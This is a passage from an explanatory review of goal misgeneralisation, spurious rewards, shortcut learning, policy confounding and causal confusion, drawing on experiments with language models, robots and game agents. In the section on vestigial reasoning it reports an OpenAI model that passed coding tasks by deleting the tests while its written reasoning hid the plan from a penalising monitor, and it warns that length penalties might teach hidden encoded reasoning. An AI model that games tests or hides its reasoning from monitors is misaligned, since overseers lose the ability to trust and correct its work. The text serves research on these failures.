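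Only one in five M rollouts has the tic, so under Geodesic's rule those rollouts fall further behind the other four. If each combination of method and tic has its own score, the tic's overall rate rises slightly above 15% and then drops below it. A trait that starts in most of the good rollouts would become nearly universal. So the sign of the covariance correctly predicts whether the tic's rate first rises or falls under both rules, but the lasting rate of 20% depends on the idealised update.

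A language model does not keep a separate score for each combination, and Geodesic proposes an experiment to test which rule describes it better. Researchers would plant a trait that doesn't affect reward, such as calling software bugs goblins, in a chosen share of a model's example answers. They would then measure how the trait's frequency after reinforcement learning depends on its frequency before.

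### Pigeons fed by a clock

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1948 that coincidence alone could establish a behaviour. For *"Superstition" in the Pigeon*, he put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock delivered food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed distinct routines. One made two or three anticlockwise turns between deliveries, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner proposed that food strengthened whatever the bird was doing when the food arrived, which made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery.

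John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and published a rival account in 1971. They recorded when in the interval each behaviour occurred, and found that the birds behaved much more alike than Skinner's explanation would suggest. The birds came to peck as the food became due, mostly near where it appeared. Turning, pacing and similar movements occurred earlier in the interval, when food hardly ever came, so coincidence with food could not easily explain them. Pecking was also hard to explain this way, because in early sessions the birds were more likely to have their heads in the food opening when food arrived, and pecking took over only later.

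Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the expectation of food brings out behaviours that pigeons already have, and that chance pairings with food do little to create new ones. Researchers have since had to choose between similar explanations for why some language models improved when trained with random rewards.

### Rewards drawn at random

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Even rewarding wrong answers raised accuracy by at least 15 points.

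Random rewards have zero covariance with every trait, so the covariance rule predicts no change on average. Two features of actual training can still cause change. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a safeguard in their training algorithm that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token with probability 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. A token with probability 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Because clipping limits increases only for unlikely tokens, many random updates can together strengthen what the model already tended to do. Qwen, for example, already tended to write its reasoning as computer code, a habit associated with its better answers.

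The other feature is luck. Clay and colleagues point out that a model samples its most probable responses most often, so random rewards reinforce those responses most often. Common responses also receive more of the below-average scores, though, so this can't be the whole explanation. The resulting increases and decreases in probability cancel only on average over many runs, and within a single run the probabilities drift. When a response's probability drifts close to certainty, the model rarely produces any alternative for an update to strengthen, so the probability tends to stay there. The behaviour that was most common at the start is already closest to that point. Genetic drift is a similar process in biology, in which a gene variant can take over a small population without being useful.

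Some of the improvement may not reflect better reasoning. *MATH-500* is older than the model, and its problems may have been in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the measured starting accuracy was probably too low, because the test's format didn't suit the untrained model. Training with random rewards did little for a version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions, and little or nothing for Llama.

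*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the contamination and the clipping explanations. It argues that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its choices are spread. It also argues that how good the model already is matters more, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

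#### Changing the prompts

Clay and colleagues tested how the result depends on the training prompts. They gave random rewards between 0 and 1 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of OLMo 3, an openly documented model without Qwen's strong leaning towards mathematics. The models trained on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 prompts about many subjects.

Qwen improved on the narrow set, as in the original experiment. On the broad set it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another, while its entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high. In a version of OLMo that had been through supervised fine-tuning, entropy rose sharply after about 400 steps of broad training, and scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following collapsed together.

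Narrow training made the same OLMo model slightly more certain, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on the other two benchmarks fell by only two or three points. Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow random training strengthens the model's existing tendencies, which helps if they are correct and does harm if they aren't.

This fits Qwen better than OLMo. A model that gets 86% of school problems right should mostly have had good habits to sharpen, unless the training problems were much harder or the sharpening affected something else, such as the layout of its answers. The narrow set also repeated each prompt far more often, so the comparison changed two things at once. Clay and colleagues think the repetition is what pushes the policy towards its existing tendencies.

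#### Changing the model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it was trained on. They took two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully chosen text. They generated a set of responses from each version, gave the responses random rewards, and trained both versions on each set with the same rewards. They ran each combination of version and response set 16 times.

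| Source of responses | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from identical material, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems, so memorised test answers are also unlikely to explain these gains. They propose that the later version had abilities it wasn't yet using reliably, and that almost any training on the task could bring them out.

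When the later version trained on the earlier one's responses, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, but a single run gained 66.5. The other 15 runs therefore gained only about 0.4 points each on average, which looks much more like occasional luck than a consistent effect. When the later version trained on its own responses, its gains depended less on one run.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised a model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but accuracy never rose above 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction alone seems to have made the model produce mathematical working, which random rewards could then strengthen by chance. This resembles Staddon and Simmelhag's account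 of the pigeons, in which the situation brings out a behaviour the animal already has.

*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But their results agree that a model can change substantially under a reward that carries no information, and that its earlier training strongly influences the direction of that change.

### Reasoning that outlives its use

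Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the answer. Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that reinforcement learning often fails to remove the parts of this reasoning that don't help, and that some of them are left over from an earlier stage of training, like a vestigial organ.

The argument uses a loan-approval experiment from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for following a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. Early in training, a chain of thought that treats being Canadian as a reason for approval makes approval more likely, so that text tends to be rewarded and becomes more common. Later, the model may learn to base its answer directly on the applicant's nationality. Rollouts with and without the explanation then score the same,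 so the reward favours neither keeping the text nor removing it, as with the tic once every rollout uses M.

Arditi and colleagues also found that the model mentioned some attributes more after training and others less. It tended to mention an attribute more if using it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less if using it had correlated with wrong answers. Biddulph illustrates this with income. A model that mentions an applicant's income will usually treat a high income as a reason to approve. This earns reward if the hidden rule is to approve people with a positive net income, and loses reward if the rule is the reverse. Under the reversed rule, the reasoning that scores best ignores income or focuses on something irrelevant, such as a master's degree. Training then strengthens that irrelevant text, as the covariance rule would predict.

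Arditi tested whether the trained model still needed its reasoning by making it give a recommendation immediately. The model had followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the network could mostly apply the rule without writing out its reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

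The figures support a weaker conclusion. If guessing would be right half the time, the model kept between about half and two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The rest may have depended on the reasoning, or on the model being used to writing something before answering. A few rounds of practice at answering directly would help separate these possibilities. Another useful check would be to replace the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length, because extra tokens give a network more steps of computation regardless of their content.

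Biddulph extends the idea to an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalised it for mentioning this plan, it wrote long attempts at a real solution and then deleted the tests anyway. The long attempts could be left over from a time when the model was trying to solve the problem, though Biddulph calls this account speculative. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* gives a similar reading of the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which OpenAI's o3 model produced in its reasoning. Repeating a word seems unlikely to have made the reasoning more efficient, and the model's language may have drifted because nothing in the reward prevented it.

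One reader objected that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if developers rewarded only the final result, penalised length and tested the model on familiar inputs. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably work, since it gives the shorter of two equally successful rollouts a higher score. Neither reported an experiment. Biddulph also warned that the penalty might teach a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, making its reasoning harder to monitor.

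## Why training cannot single out the intended rule

In the robot's training corridors, every trip that ended at the parcel also ended at the red door. Going to the parcel and going to the red door had the same covariance with reward, so the covariance rule predicts that the two traits will grow together. In a building where parcels lie beside blue doors, the robot can no longer do both. The training reward cannot have determined which it will do, because both rules always earned the same amount.

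### The underdetermination argument

Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* a theory when it fits a rival theory equally well. The same argument applies to training:

1. At least two rules earn the same reward in every training situation. "Drive to the parcel" and "drive to the red door" are such a pair.
2. The training algorithm gets its information about the intended objective only from those rewards.
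3. The rewards therefore cannot favour one rule over the other.
4. The trained policy still behaves in some particular way once the rules come apart, so something other than reward has decided which one it learned.

The first premise depends on which situations training includes, and it can be false. If training included a single parcel beside a blue door, the two rules would earn different rewards there. But other pairs of rules would still earn the same rewards, such as "drive to the parcel" and "drive to the nearest cardboard".

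*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple network did well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than chance when the shapes changed corners, so it had learned position. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned that rule. Which rule a network learned therefore depended on its design as well as on the training pictures.

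Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a *shortcut* if it works on new data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ. They use *inductive bias* to mean the assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others, and list four sources: the network's architecture, the training data, the quantity that training minimises, and the procedure that minimises it.

Training can fail to single out the intended objective even when some training situations distinguish it from the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which a share $\alpha$ of the situations are distinguishing and rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training stops short of the best possible policy, say within $\varepsilon$ of its average reward. The paper proves that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy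 that training could accept pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly on the intended objective. For example, if one corridor in a hundred has its parcel away from the red door, a robot that always drives to red doors loses at most 0.01 of average reward, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best could end with that robot.

### What the argument leaves open

None of this shows that the wrong rule is more likely than the intended one. The argument works equally well if the parcel and the door are swapped, so it gives no reason to expect either rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theorem concerns whether misgeneralisation is possible and does not model inductive bias.

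Counting the rival rules doesn't help predict which one a robot will learn. Endlessly many rules agree with "drive to the parcel" in training, including "drive to the parcel until 2030 and then to the lift", which nobody expects a robot to learn. Singling out the intended rule can also take very little extra information. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) derived two candidate rewards for the coin-collecting game of the same name, "get the coin" and "go right", and a single answer from a person was enough to choose between them.

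Some people expect training to favour the simplest rule. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* offers a geometric reason. In a space with three parameters, a rule that fixes one of them occupies a plane, while a rule that fixes two occupies only a line, so training should find the simpler rule more often. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Neither the post nor the comment includes an experiment, but research on image classifiers is relevant to both suggestions.

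### Simple features and available features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks prefer simple features, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. It defined one feature as simpler than another if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the classes using that feature.

In one test, researchers trained networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half identified the class. After training, the researchers shuffled one half at random among the test images. Shuffling the digits made the networks fail, but shuffling the photographs had no effect. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn from.

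In another test, the simple feature predicted the right class only 95% of the time, while each of several complex features always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature and misclassified about 5% of new examples. So simplicity bias can lead networks to favour a simple feature even when more accurate ones are available. But the networks had classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, presumably by memorising many of the exceptions, which left little error for further training to correct.

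The result may depend on the usual way of training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits and photographs and reports finding networks that do use the photographs. The method used to find them treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that earlier work had often conflated. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often, and amplified the shortcut's signal. When both were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on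 the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, enlarging the circle made a standard image network rely on it more.

The two properties also affect each other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut agreed more closely with the true label.

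Availability can decide a tie, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the robot drives on when the sum $w_d x_d + w_p x_p$ is large, where $x_d$ and $x_p$ are the strengths of its door and parcel signals and both weights start at zero. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its signal. If the door signal has strength 3 and the parcel signal has strength 1, the door's weight grows three times as fast, and its contribution to the sum grows nine times as fast. After training, a red door without a parcel produces 90% of the sum that the two produce together, and a parcel beside a blue door produces 10%.

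This robot is a linear model, the kind that Hermann and colleagues found nearly unbiased. But further training could correct the weights in their models because the two features sometimes disagreed in the data, which never happens in the robot's corridors.

### The order of learning

In the update formula, each drive counts in proportion to $R-b$, its reward minus the average. If the robot first learns to find red doors and soon succeeds in every drive, $R$ and $b$ are both 1 and the updates stop, so it learns nothing more about parcels. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that the usual training objective for image classifiers encourages them to stop learning once they have a simple predictor. They also point to a related effect in animals, known as blocking. An animal that already expects food after a flash of light may fail to learn that another, equally reliable signal predicts food.

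*Representation biases* (2025) reports that networks tend to favour the features they learn first. When researchers reversed the order by training a network on the harder feature first, the gap between it and the easier feature narrowed, but order did not explain all of it.

The review *Position* (2026) describes evidence that networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones. An image classifier first learns differences between the average images of each class, and only later learns how groups of pixels vary together. Language models learn early on which word tends to follow which. But the review warns that networks may actually prefer frequent patterns, which could look like a preference for simple ones if the frequent patterns in nature also happen to be simple. Researchers also use several definitions of simplicity that are not equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*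 (2026) points out, so no one can use "the simplest rule wins" to predict what a network will learn without first choosing a definition.

### Weighing simplicity against accuracy

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine these factors in one formula. They treat learning as an attempt to write down the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule $p$ then has a total cost of

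$$L(p)+N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

Say a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.3 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and costs nothing extra. The intended rule becomes cheaper once

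$$N>\frac{1000-100}{0.3-0}=3000.$$

The robot is the extreme case because its shortcut never fails in training. The denominator is therefore zero, and no number of similar drives will bring about the change.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. The digits' colour also predicted the answer, but less reliably than their shape. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and actual turning points had a correlation of 0.976. In the theory, the change is sudden, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

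They estimated $L(p)$ by measuring how quickly a network learned each feature when nothing else was informative. "Simple" in this theory therefore in effect means "quick to learn", which is close to the commenter's suggestion about order.

The theory also predicts that extra data can do harm. In some versions, the images carried small watermarks that revealed the answer but differed between image sources, so learning them all took many examples. The networks used the digit's shape when trained on moderate amounts of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on large amounts. The watermarks would be useless on images from a new source. A robot with enough practice might likewise learn to recognise each training building by its carpet and remember where the staff there leave the post.

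### When the policy creates the coincidence itself

The office staff created a misleading coincidence by putting the parcels beside the red door. A policy can also create one through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, imagine a robot that fetches coffee along one corridor and makes copies in a printer room. One day someone blocks the corridor, so the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee. It comes back with copies, because it had previously entered that room only when somebody wanted them.

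They call this *policy confounding*. Their definition starts from a *state representation* $\Phi$, which keeps some of the variables that describe a situation and ignores the rest. A policy $\pi$ confounds the representation if, for some situation $s_t$ and action $a_t$,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s_t),a_t)\neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t),$$

or if the corresponding probabilities for the next situation differ. The left side is the reward that follows when the policy has brought itself into a situation with those values. On the right, "do" means that someone sets the values from outside. Every situation that matches them then counts, including those the policy never reaches.

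#### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze. The agent observes a green or purple signal, then must travel right and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong goal and −0.1 for every step. The agent always observes its location, but it observes the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

An agent that wanders at random needs both the signal and its location to predict its reward. A trained agent moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest path from there. Its location therefore reveals the signal, so its representation can drop the colour without any loss of reward. When this agent reaches the green goal on its own, it always earns 1. If someone placed it there, the reward could be 1 or −1, depending on the signal that its representation has dropped.

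Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and tested them in a version with ice in the middle. The ice pushed agents between the upper and lower paths, in either direction. An agent that relies only on location then continues to the wrong goal. The agents' average return on the icy maze rose early in training and fell again once they committed to their preferred paths. The positions after the slip were not new, because agents could also reach them in the ordinary maze.

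To check that forgetting the signal was the cause, the researchers swapped the colour in the agent's record of past observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect near the goals. By 30,000 steps that effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared, while the signal's influence at the starting point had kept growing.

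So the agent first learned to use the signal where it mattered and then lost this ability. During early exploration it encountered distinguishing situations, such as standing on the lower path after a green signal, but these stopped occurring as its policy improved. In reinforcement learning, the first premise of the underdetermination argument can therefore be false at the start of training and become true later.

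#### What makes it better or worse

DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experiences, kept working on the ice when the store held 100,000 experiences. It got worse when the store held only the latest 10,000, nearly all from similar policies. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but not in another maze, Key2Door.

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) used Key2Door to study the role of the baseline in the update formula. The agent has to collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Even if it moves at random, it has the key 83% of the time when it reaches the last position before the door. If it chooses the best action 90% of the time, the figure is 99.9%. Moving right at that position is therefore almost always rewarded, even if the agent doesn't check for the key.

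Without a baseline, moving right counts as 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the rare failures contribute nothing to the update. With a baseline that averages over both cases, these values become 0.305 and −0.695 for the random agent, and 0.006 and −0.994 for the better agent. A rare attempt without the key therefore influences the better agent's update far more than a routine success does. Agents trained with the baseline still performed well when they started next to the door without the key, while agents trained without the baseline performed poorly.

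The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it matters when batches are small. Many versions of PPO also rescale these figures within each batch, which removed the benefit in Suau's tests. Suau suggests that this explains why PPO failed in the earlier study.

All these experiments used tiny artificial worlds, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger ones. Suau and colleagues do cite some related evidence from more complex games, where agents came to choose actions based on the game's timer or clouds in the background, because both changed in step with the agents' usual progress.

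### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A policy trained by imitation can learn a spurious correlation from an expert's demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. The images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the human's actions very well, but on the road the light stays off until the network itself brakes. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

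In this kind of failure, called *causal confusion*, a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. Unusually, more information can make the policy worse. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in several standard control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on demonstrations it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played.

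The same pattern appears in earlier results on simulated driving. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't. But it averaged 6.5 collisions when driving, compared with 3.4 for the other network, and needed more than twice as many interventions. A developer who chose between them by prediction error would have picked the worse driver.

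The T-Maze agent's own behaviour maintains the coincidence its habit depends on, so the habit works until something pushes the agent off its path. The imitator's habit can fail as soon as the imitator takes control, because the expert whose behaviour maintained the coincidence is no longer acting.

Some researchers attribute these failures to *covariate shift*, in which small errors take the imitator into situations that the expert never demonstrated. This does happen, but it doesn't easily explain why hiding the dashboard would help. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies a common form of causal confusion in which the policy repeats its previous action. For instance, a driving network may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Reward models may be vulnerable too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three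 robot tasks in which systems that learned a reward from human comparisons picked up the wrong causes, even with large numbers of comparisons.

### Do pretrained models still need the shortcut?

Most of the networks in these experiments started from random parameters. A large pretrained model may already represent parcels, pedestrians and correct answers before task-specific training. If so, the intended feature could be as available as the shortcut, and the model would be less likely to rely on the shortcut.

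Several findings support this objection. In *Representation biases*, pretraining on the harder feature narrowed the gap. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that when a network's early layers had learned from data without the shortcut, the final layers relied more on the intended features. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining supplies some of the $L(p)$ bits a complex rule requires, so that a model can adopt the rule with fewer examples. In the calculation above, a pretrained model that needed only 200 further bits for the intended rule would switch to it after about 330 examples, down from 3,000.

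Other findings count against it. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, an early pretrained language model, learned to pick the right line of argument partly from the presence of the word "not". Its performance fell to chance when researchers removed such cues. BERT is tiny by current standards, but recent robot policies have related problems. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), general-purpose robot policies still tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and models that combine vision, language and action are largely insensitive to changes in the instruction's wording. One explanation is that the instruction is only a few words alongside a dense stream of images, so a model can understand it and still act on the images instead.

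Further training can also damage a representation that was there at the start. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that training on skewed data made later layers lose the intended features. The networks with clean early layers also made more errors when the shortcut held throughout the data, so ordinary training on such data would tend to remove that protection against the shortcut. The T-Maze agent had not been pretrained, but it too lost a rule it had already learned.

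Pretraining also makes proxies more available. A model pretrained on much of the web can probably represent "what a teacher would mark as correct" about as easily as "what is correct", and the two agree in most training tasks.

The objection therefore affects which rule we should expect a model to learn, but the underdetermination argument still holds. The objection seems most plausible for familiar concepts and brief training. It is less reassuring for long reinforcement learning, where the policy's own actions narrow the experience it learns from. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image models, robots and small language models, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often today's largest language models take the shortcut.

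If a model does represent both features, developers might be able to specify which one it should use. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tries this with pictures of land and water birds in which the background always matches the bird. Because the labels give no basis for choosing between bird and background, the paper tests whether the network's internal representations can be used to make the choice.

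## Agents that competently pursued the wrong thing

To find out whether a policy has learned the proxy or the intended objective, researchers have to separate the two after training and watch what the policy does. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate in deep reinforcement learning that a skilled agent can keep pursuing the proxy. Later experiments found similar behaviour in other systems and began to trace how it develops. These experiments vary widely in how clearly they distinguish a goal from a habit or from a failure to respond to a change.

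### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a suite of video games that generates new levels automatically so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves. The agents saw only the screen and trained with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end in training, but in the test levels it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

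The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often a policy that could not see the coin collected it. Their agents missed the coin less often than that policy did, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Averaged over ten training runs, their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected it only by accident.

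The agents might have been running to the right or heading for the wall at the end. The agent that could pass through that wall kept going right all 114 times it reached it, so "move right" describes the behaviour better. The component that estimated future reward, however, gave higher estimates for the wall, and in 950 images from different parts of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

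Moving right counts as a goal under both definitions of goal misgeneralisation, because the agents made their way right through levels they had never seen. But the evidence for a goal is fairly weak, since a rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce much the same behaviour. A level where the agent had to go left first to reach the end would be a harder test.

### Corners, colours and keys

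In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a newly generated maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The walls differed from maze to maze, so the mouse needed a different route each time, which makes its behaviour better evidence of a goal than always running right. Agents still used location as a proxy when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

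In a second maze experiment, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent couldn't learn to rely on its location. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match either the shape or the colour of its old target. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent was evidently pursuing yellow objects, but whether this was a mistake depends on what its designers wanted, since nothing in training had indicated that shape mattered more than colour.

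In the third game, keys and chests, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed that ratio, so half the keys were useless and collecting them only delayed the remaining rewards. The agents still routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

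Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to pursue keys partly because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests. Keys and reward were never perfectly linked, as the coin and the end of the level had been. The agents also still opened some chests. Collecting keys had been a means to a reward, and the agents kept doing it when it no longer served that purpose.

This is close to the devaluation test. Surplus keys were worthless, and the screen showed both the inventory and the remaining chests. The agents kept collecting keys anyway, which looks like a habit with respect to chests, although they still had to navigate flexibly to reach each key. They may also have failed to respond to the surplus because they had never met one in training. They also chased the inventory display, which supports that explanation because it suggests they were drawn to anything resembling a key,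 whether or not they needed it.

### Following a misleading partner

Researchers designed those games to separate a proxy from the intended objective. Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had built to study learning from demonstrations. The agent moved around a three-dimensional world with five coloured spheres and had to visit them in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. It could also observe the reward it had just received.

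The agent's task was to visit spheres in the correct order. During training, a partner controlled by a fixed program sometimes visited them in that order, and it could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order after it had gone. Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles, kept losing reward, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and lost little reward.

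The agent was pursuing a goal, because it kept up with the partner across unfamiliar terrain. Its training may have made that goal easy to learn, because the agent had to predict the partner's position relative to itself as well as earn rewards. Its behaviour towards the spheres looks more like a habit. The agent could see the penalties, so it had more information than the rats did when they pressed a lever without receiving any pellets.

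The agent may instead never have learned to abandon a partner after a penalty. Its parameters did not change during the test, so it could respond that way only if training had already taught it to, and following a reliable partner would rarely have taught it this. Testing how the agent responds to a penalty when it is alone would help check this explanation. If it changes course, it can use the signal, and the partner's presence must be overriding it.

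### When the situation changes during the task

In Shah and colleagues' monster game, the situation changes only because the game goes on for longer. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it meets a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields earn no points, so once the monsters are gone the agent should concentrate on apples.

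Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They then tested all the agents for 200 steps. The agents trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than the others, even after destroying the monsters. Those trained for 100 steps did almost exactly as well as those trained for 200, and both groups picked up shields at about the rate of a random policy once no monsters remained.

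The agents could see the whole grid, so this too resembles a devaluation test. But the short-episode agents still ate apples, so they had only partly adopted the proxy. They may have kept a weakened habit of taking shields, or failed to use the absence of monsters as a cue because they had seldom experienced it. Their behaviour provides little evidence that they pursued shields as a goal the way the mouse pursued the corner.

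Another agent caused the change through its own success. It earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down on a grid with room for ten trees. While $n$ trees remained and there was space for more, the probability that a new one would appear at each step was

$$r=\max\!\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

This is about 0.29 with nine trees left, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The best strategy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

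The agent learned continuously, with no separate training and testing phases. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped trees, so getting better at chopping always raised its reward. It then destroyed nearly all the trees, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

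Shah and colleagues interpret the deforestation as misgeneralisation towards chopping trees as fast as possible. This seems the weakest of their examples of a wrong goal, because the agent had little experience of shortages when it caused one and may not have learned that trees would grow back more slowly when few were left. It also changed its behaviour once it had experienced a shortage. An engineer would still want to prevent the failure, since an agent may not get another chance after destroying a forest.

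### Wrong conclusions from examples

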